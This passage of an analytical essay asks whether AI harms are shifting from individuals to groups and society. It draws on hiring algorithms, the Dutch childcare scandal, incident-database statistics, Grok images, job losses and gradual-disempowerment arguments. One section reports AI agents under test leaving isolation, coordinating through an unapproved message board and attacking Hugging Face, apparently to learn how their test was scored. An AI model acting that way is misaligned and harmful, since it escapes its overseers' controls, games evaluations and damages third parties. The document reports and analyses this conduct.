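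This objection is strong against the example if employers rank people to fill a fixed number of jobs, but weaker if they screen out everyone below a cut-off, as pymetrics's standard method did. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranking can affect who goes without one. The paper accepts that the worry would be especially serious if sharing made people of a particular race or gender more likely to be excluded entirely.

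It is also unclear which scale of harm the shared tool produces. Each of the 100 excluded applicants has suffered a graver individual harm than anybody would have with independent tools. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the group is harmed too. A societal harm would require something more, such as a general loss of trust that hiring is fair. So the third premise gives better support to the claim that harms will be graver and reach further than to the claim that they will move from individuals to society.

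### How quickly wide use arrives

The third premise also assumes that capable systems spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have become the best-known sceptics that this will happen quickly, beginning with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people and institutions adopt in their usual way, rather than as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on progress in capabilities. On this view, a model that can do an accountant's work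 doesn't change accountancy until firms have reorganised around it and worked out who is liable for its mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also doubt that anybody can predict the social effects of a technology from its capabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that AI companions, and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. The manipulation of elections, which many people had called imminent, had not materialised by September 2025. People have attempted it since, for example with the fake video of Catherine Connolly, but attempting to manipulate an election falls well short of stealing one.

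The view seems right about institutions that are slow to change, but it applies less to those that have already changed. Bommasani and colleagues cite figures showing that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Those employers have already adopted algorithmic screening, which is the slow step, so if their suppliers replace an old scoring model with a more capable one, the new model could reach millions of applicants at the next update.

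Narayanan (2026) himself says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the "normal technology" view is correct unless and until the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. This is faster progress inside a laboratory, and Narayanan expects no single laboratory milestone to put everybody out of work. On the evidence so far, slow adoption looks like a good reason to expect larger harms later than the capability trend alone would suggest, but a weaker reason to think they won't come.

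### Fewer checks, but also fewer mistakes

Greater capability could reduce human checking in two ways. First, people may hand over longer pieces of work. Someone who asks an AI agent for a single paragraph can read it, but someone who hands over a week's programming will probably look at the result and skip most of the steps. Second, systems may handle more cases than people can review. Positions in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues say that people could not feasibly have reviewed them all. An applicant the system did not recommend was therefore unlikely to get further attention from a hiring manager. In this case, the lack of checking owed little to the system's capability, because a fairly simple classifier was enough to cause it.

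The best objection to the fourth premise is that better systems also make fewer mistakes, so less checking may be reasonable. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims with software that gets 5% of them wrong. Human reviewers catch half of the errors, which leaves 250 people with a wrong decision. The office then buys a system with an error rate of 1% and dismisses the reviewers. Now 100 people get a wrong decision, so by this count the combined change has done more good than harm.

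The answer depends partly on how widely the new system is used. If it is so cheap that the government also uses it for four other benefits, with 10,000 claims each, the number of wrong decisions rises to 500, twice what it was. The system may also make the same mistake for every claimant with, say, two surnames, whereas human reviewers' mistakes are scattered. Once the reviewers have gone, nobody in the office has the job of noticing such errors.

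The same is true of the shared hiring tool. If its error rate fell from 10% to 1%, it would wrongly reject only a tenth as many good applicants. But greater accuracy does little to stop employers who share a tool from making the same errors, so the chance that all ten wrongly rejected the same person would be one in a hundred. That is 100 million times the chance with ten independent tools that each had a 10% error rate.

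### Whether protections keep pace

Grey and Segerie believe that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which leaves safety measures "consistently behind the curve". They cite a summer 2025 index in which the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, graded leading AI companies on their plans for managing extreme risks from future AI, and none scored above a D.

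Those grades are bad, but they are weak support for the fifth premise. They are more than a year old, and they measure companies' preparations for systems that did not yet exist, not the protection a jobseeker or a voter has today. A single set of grades also cannot show whether protections are catching up or falling further behind, because that would take at least two measurements and a way to compare them with the growth in capability.

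Defenders can use capable AI as well. A model that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to a company repairing them as to a criminal exploiting them. Jackson and colleagues describe a method of modelling risk that explicitly includes defences, so that better defences can offset better attacks. They also warn that AI can shift the balance between attack and defence, and that traditional methods struggle to keep up with these shifts.

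Automated decisions can be easier to audit than human ones. Bommasani and colleagues could put the same applicants through 495 models and compare the results, which would be practically impossible with 495 human recruiters. But auditors need access to the data, which most researchers who study hiring don't have. These researchers had it because the company pymetrics agreed to share it. An earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had looked only at the combined results, which hide the racial gaps.

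The argument that AI spreads slowly actually makes the fifth premise more convincing. If organisations take years to adopt new tools, hospitals and town councils will also take years to adopt new defences, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day of its release. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept part of this, since they describe resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. It is therefore fair to say that many protections are inadequate now, but the stronger claim that they fall further behind as capability grows is still largely conjecture.

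### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Simple systems have already done societal harm, although all five premises are about greater capability. In the best-known case, the Dutch tax administration began using a risk model in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

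Officials who found a minor mistake in these investigations, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, often demanded that the parents repay the benefit for the entire year. They wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. The investigations harmed tens of thousands of families. Some owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax officials. The government resigned the next month.

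The case includes individual, group and societal harms. A mother wrongly assigned a debt suffered an individual harm, and people without Dutch nationality suffered a group harm because the model rated them as higher risk. The committee's conclusion describes a societal harm, since everyone in the Netherlands has an interest in a tax office that obeys the law and in courts that correct it when it does not.

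The software behind this was primitive by 2026 standards and was only part of the cause. It affected whom officials investigated, while the harsh repayments came from how officials and courts applied the law. A more accurate model might have flagged fewer innocent parents for investigation, but a parent who really had forgotten a signature would have faced the same penalty.

All of this is compatible with the six-step argument. Its second premise is that capability raises the maximum harm a system can do, which leaves room for weak systems to do a great deal. But the Dutch case makes it harder to attribute every societal harm from AI to growing capability. The harm was so large because the organisation that used the model was powerful and the courts and parliament failed to stop it. If the same conditions explain many other societal harms, a government could prevent much of the damage by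 changing its own rules, whatever happens to the technology.

### What a larger share would leave open

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it is about the share of harm that is group or societal. For that share to rise, group and societal harms would have to grow faster than individual ones, and this isn't among the premises. Some of the premises suggest that individual harms will grow too. A fault that reaches a million people may wrong each of them individually, and a benefits office that has dismissed its reviewers can ruin individual claimants as easily as it can damage the rule of law. The argument needs a further premise about relative rates of growth, which is hard to test while there is no common unit for measuring a lost pension and a damaged election.

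Even if the conclusion is correct, it says less than people may think. Pretend for a moment that a common unit exists, and that individual harms and larger-scale harms now come to 100 units each. Here are three possible futures:

| | Individual harm | Group and societal harm | Group and societal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both grow | 150 | 600 | 80% |
| Only the larger-scale harms grow | 100 | 400 | 80% |
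| Both shrink | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The share rises from 50% to 80% in all three futures. In the first, individuals suffer 50% more harm than they do today and need more help than they get now. In the last, societal harms have also fallen, and the share has risen only because individual harms fell faster. We can't tell which of these futures has happened from the 80% share alone.

If societal harms come to make up a larger share of all harm from AI, that does not show that individual harms matter less. A Dutch parent who has to repay money she never owed is just as badly off whether harms like hers make up half of the total or a fifth, and the state owes her the same correction. A government with a limited budget might decide to spend more on societal harms and less on cases like hers. To justify that, it would need a way to weigh a grave loss to one person against a smaller loss to many, and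 the fact that AI is becoming more capable does not provide one.

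## What recorded harms show at each scale

If a growing share of the harm from AI falls on groups and societies, as the six-step argument concludes, the record of past harms ought to show it. The sign to look for is a rising share of harm at the larger scales that neither growth in use nor growth in reporting can explain. A rise in the number of incidents is not enough, because that number depends on at least three things:

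recorded incidents ≈ amount of use × harms per use × chance that someone records the harm

Suppose a database lists 80 individual harms and 20 societal ones in a year. If people use AI twice as much the next year and nothing else changes, the database will list 160 and 40, and the societal share will still be 20%. If its editors also search harder for political deepfakes and find twice as many societal harms as they otherwise would, it will list 160 and 80. The societal share will then be 33%, although AI is no more dangerous per use at either scale.

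### Counts, use and reporting

The raw count of recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the Stanford AI Index (cited in *The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026). But use grew quickly too. ChatGPT alone went from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

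Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check incident counts, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news stories. The database mostly tracked what journalists found interesting, and its monthly counts from 2019 to early 2025 had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collision reports, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly.

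Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in harm per conversation. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of such conversations fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because the paper applies OpenAI's data on its own models to every other company's chatbots. The paper's own model gives only a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

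Deepfake incidents come closest to showing a rise beyond what more use and more reporting would explain. Abraham and colleagues adjusted 296 of them for media attention, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of tools, measured by how many people had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub. The adjusted level jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. But bookmarks are a poor measure of use and miss people who simply download an app. The incidents also range from scams against one pensioner to fake political speeches, so the jump does not show whether harm grew for individuals, groups or society.

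### Who was harmed, and where the harm began

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, classified the victims in all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. Members of the public were harmed in 39% of incidents, users of the system in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. The categories overlap, so a child harmed at school counts as both vulnerable and a member of the public. "Public" here means people harmed while doing something they cannot avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Most of them suffered individual harms, so the 39% is not a measure of societal harm.

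*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, sorts incidents by where the harm first arose, which is closer to sorting them by scale. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents and analysed the 1,901 that involved companies with suitable risk reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. In another, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The researchers used a language model to classify where each harm first arose and checked a sample by hand. Setting aside seven incidents, the harm arose in the system's own output in 1,107 (58%), in the way people used or encountered it in 472 (25%), and only in aggregate in 315 (17%).

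These figures probably understate harm at the larger scales, because the coding rules count only the first place where harm occurred. If a false output led to an unfair hearing for one defendant and then weakened trust in the courts, the case would count only under "output".

The study was designed to test whether companies warn investors about the harms their systems later cause, but its counts also allow a rough check for a shift. It defines "system failures" as cases where a system breaks, makes errors or is attacked, and "social system harms" as damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

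| | 2016–2023 | 2024 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 418 | 378 |
| Social system harms | 99 | 70 |
| Social system harms per 100 system failures | 24 | 19 |

The second period is about a third as long as the first, so both kinds became much more frequent. But social system harms grew more slowly, while the argument implies they should have grown faster. This is weak evidence, because the sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and incidents where nobody could name a company. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the sample. If societal harm has been growing mainly through anonymous deepfakes and propaganda, most of that growth would be missing from this table.

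Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms. They suggest that harms to the public at large rarely give an individual a claim against the company, so investors have little reason to worry about them. This fits Smuha's point that individual complaints are a poor way to find societal harm.

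### Coding the same incident at two scales

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, each coded once for harm to a child or small group and once for harm to a wider population. At a high school near Baltimore, for example, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a loss of liberty for the student and an erosion of due process for everyone else.

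The study found both levels of harm in 1,219 incidents, or 92%, and concluded that harm to one child is frequently linked to harm to many. The link is real in some cases, such as when fake nude images of one girl spread through a school. But the method asks coders to enter a code at each level, and they can nearly always think of some wider interest that an incident affects. Because almost every incident adds one to the count at each level, the data also could not show a shift between levels.

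The study is more useful for understanding the role of capability. The coders traced 779 incidents mainly to how people and organisations designed, deployed or oversaw a system, 297 to misuse, and 196 to technical failures of the model. The rest involved data handling. Coders agreed only moderately on these causes, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 779 and 196 is large. Misuse can still depend on capability, since nobody could have made convincing fake nudes with 2015 software.

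### Severity ratings

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The model scores each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories, such as physical, psychological and "epistemic" harm (damage to what people know).

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, as did the share caused intentionally. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. This suggests that as systems improved, a smaller share of recorded harms came from systems that did not work and a larger share came from people using working systems to do harm. It does not suggest that harms moved to larger scales, because most fraud has individual victims.

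Incidents rated moderate or worse in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, while Stanford's count of all incidents rose by 56%. So harms may be becoming more serious, but an incident can score in several categories and still have only one victim, as when a scam leaves someone poor, ill and ashamed.

The ratings are also imprecise. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. According to the AI Incident Database, severity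 levels are also not equivalent across categories, so a "severe" privacy harm need not be as bad as a "severe" injury. Adding up the scores therefore cannot show whether societal harm has overtaken individual harm.

### Why job losses rarely appear

Incident databases record events that have a date, a system and usually a victim, and that a journalist can write about. Suppose a law firm hires no trainees this year because software now drafts its contracts. The graduates it would have hired never learn that the jobs might have existed, so there is no complaint or news story for a database to record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* names labour displacement as an example of the diffuse harm that its ratings do not capture, because it builds up across many events.

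The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups 27 of them under scams and impersonation and only five under jobs, pricing and profiling combined. Another 25 concern political influence, a societal harm, but 14 of those are about Kosovo because reports of fake videos around its election led Atherton, who edits the database, to search the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

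Very common individual harms can also go unrecorded, because the hundredth sexual deepfake case at a school is less newsworthy than the first. Mengesha and colleagues point out that sexual deepfakes are now so widespread that surveys would measure them better than incident reports. The databases therefore miss harm at both ends of the scale, and it is hard to know which omission is larger.

### Individual harm: deaths of chatbot users

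In 2024 a 14-year-old American, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of intimate conversation with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others over harm to teenagers. OpenAI has faced similar claims, including one that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025.

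The deaths and the conversations are documented, but the chatbot's contribution to a death is an inference, and no court has ruled on it in the cases that settled. The inference is harder to make because chatbots have so many users. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be well over a million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others stay alive. The fact that a person who died had used a chatbot therefore doesn't establish a causal link, and the case for one depends on what their conversations contained.

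Capability matters here because older chatbots could not have sustained a convincing relationship for months. But Mengesha and colleagues' estimates suggest that harmful conversations have increased recently because use has grown, not because replies have become worse. Jiao and colleagues classified the main failure in Setzer's case as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, and a company chooses how human-like to make its chatbot.

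### Group harm: Grok's images and Workday's rejections

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X restricted the feature in January 2026, and the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations that month. Among the cases that followed, Atherton lists a report that users got Grok to "unredact" photos of women and children from the Epstein files, and a criminal case against a Pennsylvania man accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

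The 3 million figure is an estimate from a sample of 20,000 images, and the figure for children rests on only about 100 of those. The estimate is still good evidence that the total was very large. Each image of a real person is a grave individual harm. The group harm also includes women and girls posting less or leaving the site because they fear being targeted next, which the estimate did not measure.

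The capability already existed in 2023, when pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nudes of their classmates. Grok mainly added reach, since it put a similar tool inside a major social network and published the results there.

The case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, is about a less visible harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. He sued in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Her order did not decide whether the software discriminates.

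Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. A fault in the software could therefore affect a very large number of applications, but the figure is not evidence of a fault. To show a group harm, the plaintiffs would need data like the pymetrics data, with selection rates for each age group and job. If the allegation is correct, most of the damage would come from the software's wide use, because software does not need to be very capable to rank older applicants lower.

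### Societal harm: jobs, elections and runaway agents

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

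The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the 1.5 million is partly an inference because it assumes that the old trend would have continued. Attributing the gap to AI is a further inference, since high interest rates or over-hiring just after the pandemic could explain some of it. Even if AI caused all of it, the figures would not show whether AI had become able to do the work or employers only expected that it would.

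It is also debatable whether the missing jobs are a societal harm. Each is one person's loss, and an employer who decides not to hire usually has not wronged anyone in Feinberg's sense. Society would more clearly lose if professions stopped training beginners and the country later ran short of experienced lawyers or accountants, but it is too early to see that in employment figures.

AI use in election advertising is better measured. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count by Poynter that Nieman Lab reported in November. The multiple is so large partly because spending in 2024 was small; it must have been under about $62,000. Fortune reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with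 AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose that AI was used.

Those figures measure spending and disclosure, not harm. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, while others showed opponents saying things they never said. No one has shown that either kind changed a midterm result. Persily fears that politicians will dismiss real recordings as fake, but that damage would not appear in spending data. Better video generators made the ads possible, but most of the growth since 2024 is in how much the tools are used.

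The third case depends much more on capability. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open a formal investigation.

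METR could count the agents and describe what they did, but had to infer the agents' aim from their behaviour and written reasoning. The direct victim was one company, so the incident is a societal harm only if it also damaged something that people in general depend on, such as the security of shared computer systems. The evidence for that is mostly about what similar agents could do in future. Still, the attack did not involve wide public use, and weaker systems could not have organised it. The AI Incident Database (2026) had already noted a pronounced cluster of incidents involving agents that spring.

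### Replacement, addition or neither

These records contain no evidence that larger-scale harms are replacing harms to individuals. Fraud has taken a growing share of recorded incidents, harmful conversations with people at risk of suicide appear to have increased, and Grok gave far more people the means to commit an old form of abuse. If individual harms were fading as AI improved, we would expect a decline in areas like these.

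The evidence fits addition better. In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, the average yearly numbers of social system harms and system failures were both higher from 2024 onwards than before. Earlier systems also could not have carried out an attack in which hundreds of AI agents cooperated. But at the societal scale, researchers have mostly measured activity, such as money spent on ads, or changes with several possible causes, such as missing jobs. They have measured much less of the resulting damage to elections, professions or public trust.

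It is not known whether the larger harms make up a growing share. The best available comparison points slightly the other way, but it leaves out the anonymous deepfakes and slow economic changes that would matter most. A proper test would need surveys of victims, employment data that record which firms adopted AI and when, and companies' own usage figures, all collected the same way for several years.

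## How small harms can build into a societal one

Incident databases list each harm as a separate event, so if individual and group harms sometimes combine into a societal one, a database could contain every stage without showing how they connect. Kasirzadeh thinks harms could even combine into an existential catastrophe, and contrasts two ways in which AI might cause one. On the "decisive" view, the catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people need to survive. On the "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions and infrastructure until a society collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

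### From local damage to collapse

Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. The accumulative process has five stages:

1. AI systems do limited damage in separate places, for example by spreading false news or replacing workers.
2. The damage spreads because the places are connected, much as the failure of one power station can bring down a grid.
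3. Some effects strengthen their own causes. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. As damage builds up, society loses resilience, so it recovers less easily from each new shock.
5. A further shock triggers failures that society can no longer contain.

To see what losing resilience means, suppose an appeals office corrects wrong benefit decisions. With almost no backlog, it would correct half of the waiting cases each year, but this share falls by one percentage point for every 1,000 cases waiting because overworked staff leave. If software makes 4,000 new wrong decisions a year, the backlog settles at 10,000 cases, where the office corrects 40%, or 4,000 a year.

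| New wrong decisions a year | Backlog settles at | Sudden surge the office can recover from |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10,000 | Just under 30,000 cases |
| 6,000 | 20,000 | Just under 10,000 cases |
| 7,000 | Never settles | None |

With 6,000 new errors a year, a surge of 15,000 would raise the backlog to 35,000. The office would then correct only 15% of the cases, or 5,250 a year, and the backlog would keep growing. The office could have handled the same surge with 4,000 new errors a year. With 7,000, the backlog would grow even without a surge, because the office can never correct more than 6,250 cases a year.

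### A scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything. At first the problems look separate. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack larger networks. People censor what they say because they assume the government is watching. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and political and corporate resistance has kept a universal basic income from replacing the lost wages.

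Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

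The early stages are believable, but the trigger is a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. It is also doubtful that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But although the pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, it did not show that recovery is impossible. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

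Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This reading is easier to defend and still matters for ranking harms, because a country can lose honest courts or fair elections without an existential catastrophe.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum, and the total will be catastrophic. If a cyberattack alone did 10 units of harm and false news alone did 5, the second claim means they would together do much more than 15, perhaps because false news led people to ignore genuine safety instructions during the attack. Bales deliberately leaves out benefits such as better cyber defence and argues only that the whole sequence is plausible enough to explore, and neither philosopher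 gives a probability.

### Whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment

Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. He considers this the usual sense of "catastrophe", and adds that an existential one must by its nature be "the point where we failed". His reasoning seems to be that if humanity can never recover, there must have been a moment when recovery became impossible.

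With 6,000 errors a year, the appeals office reaches its point of no return when the backlog passes 30,000. But years of smaller errors brought the office close to that point, and its staff might not notice when they pass it. Ord's reason therefore supports the idea of a point of no return, but doesn't show that it must be sudden or obvious. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the same doubt, noting that discussions usually focus on separate events that would look catastrophic. Ord also describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices, so he and Kasirzadeh may disagree less than their terms suggest.

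### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no collapse and could even look like prosperity. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though imperfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
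3. If AI takes over that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Institutions already have some incentives to harm people, and AI could help them follow those incentives more effectively.
5. Power in the economy, politics or culture can bring power in the other two, so a loss of human influence in one tends to spread.
6. Eventually people cannot direct resources or events, and may not even be able to secure food or land.

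Payment for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Workers spend that money, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. States, even dictatorships, need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Culture has a cruder safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, though one spread by AI systems might survive without them.

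Competition is the proposed reason people would let this happen. A company that has staff check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, goes further, describing most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a state's income does not fully determine how it treats its citizens.

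*Position* proposes that governments tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after people. But a state funded by such a tax would depend less on its citizens, which is the danger the tax is meant to avert. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of problem a shifted burden, because redistribution may protect people's incomes but makes them more dependent on the state.

### Replies to the argument

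In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that people own the companies and machines. If wages disappear, income will go to those owners, and AI can invest it for them. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people unless AI is also misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its users don't share. Davidson guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

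This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is less reassuring about societal harm, because rule by a few hundred owners would already damage citizens' shared interest in governing themselves. Ownership also depends on the law. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends or state payments has nothing to fall back on if an official or an algorithm wrongly stops that income, and many more people would be in de Brito's position.

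Davidson also thinks people can deal with the problems as they emerge, when they will understand them better. That is sensible if people can see the problems and are still able to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but doubt that votes would have much influence if politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain the law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this test, a parliament that lets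 AI draft its bills has only delegated the work, as long as it can still reject the drafts or replace the system.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The industrial revolution reduced the influence of aristocrats, and few people regret it. But much of that influence passed to other people. The comparison depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which is a separate dispute.

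Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that worsens harm but leave out feedback that limits it. People organise against technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects different results in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but doesn't explain when they would be enough. Resistance makes a smooth worldwide decline less likely, but it may fail, and Jedlička warns that it could turn violent.

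### Which harms compound

A harm is more likely to compound if it damages the means of correcting it. In Brazil, people must use the social security app to appeal against its decisions. Arkansas handed decisions about home care to an algorithm that nobody on its staff could explain, which made mistakes harder for the state to recognise. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues more generally that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it loses some of its ability to exercise that judgement, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge the system. The paper is about an imagined 2049, but the Arkansas case looks like an early version of this process.

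Society recovers from other harms. A payment app can refund a million missing euros, and share prices regained most of their losses within a day of the 2010 flash crash. The Dutch benefits scandal is a mixed case because the country's institutions corrected themselves, but only after years of failure.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, stress that accumulated harm depends on more than the number of small failures. Repeating a claim can make it seem more credible, and personal details that someone shared for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. A later correction can also interrupt a harmful pattern. So a million unrelated errors might do less lasting damage than a few thousand that all weaken the same appeals office.

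### Recognising a threshold in advance

The appeals office looks stable with a backlog of either 10,000 or 20,000 cases, but it recovers more slowly from a small disturbance when the backlog is larger. If 1,000 extra cases arrive, a backlog of 10,000 grows to 11,000 and then falls by about 290 in the following year. A backlog of 20,000 grows to 21,000 and falls by only about 90. Slower recovery can therefore be a warning even when the backlog is steady.

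Nobody has established such thresholds for whole societies. Kasirzadeh leaves open where they lie and which early warnings would reveal them, but recommends monitoring and computer simulations. Kulveit and colleagues also list tipping points as an open question. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation.

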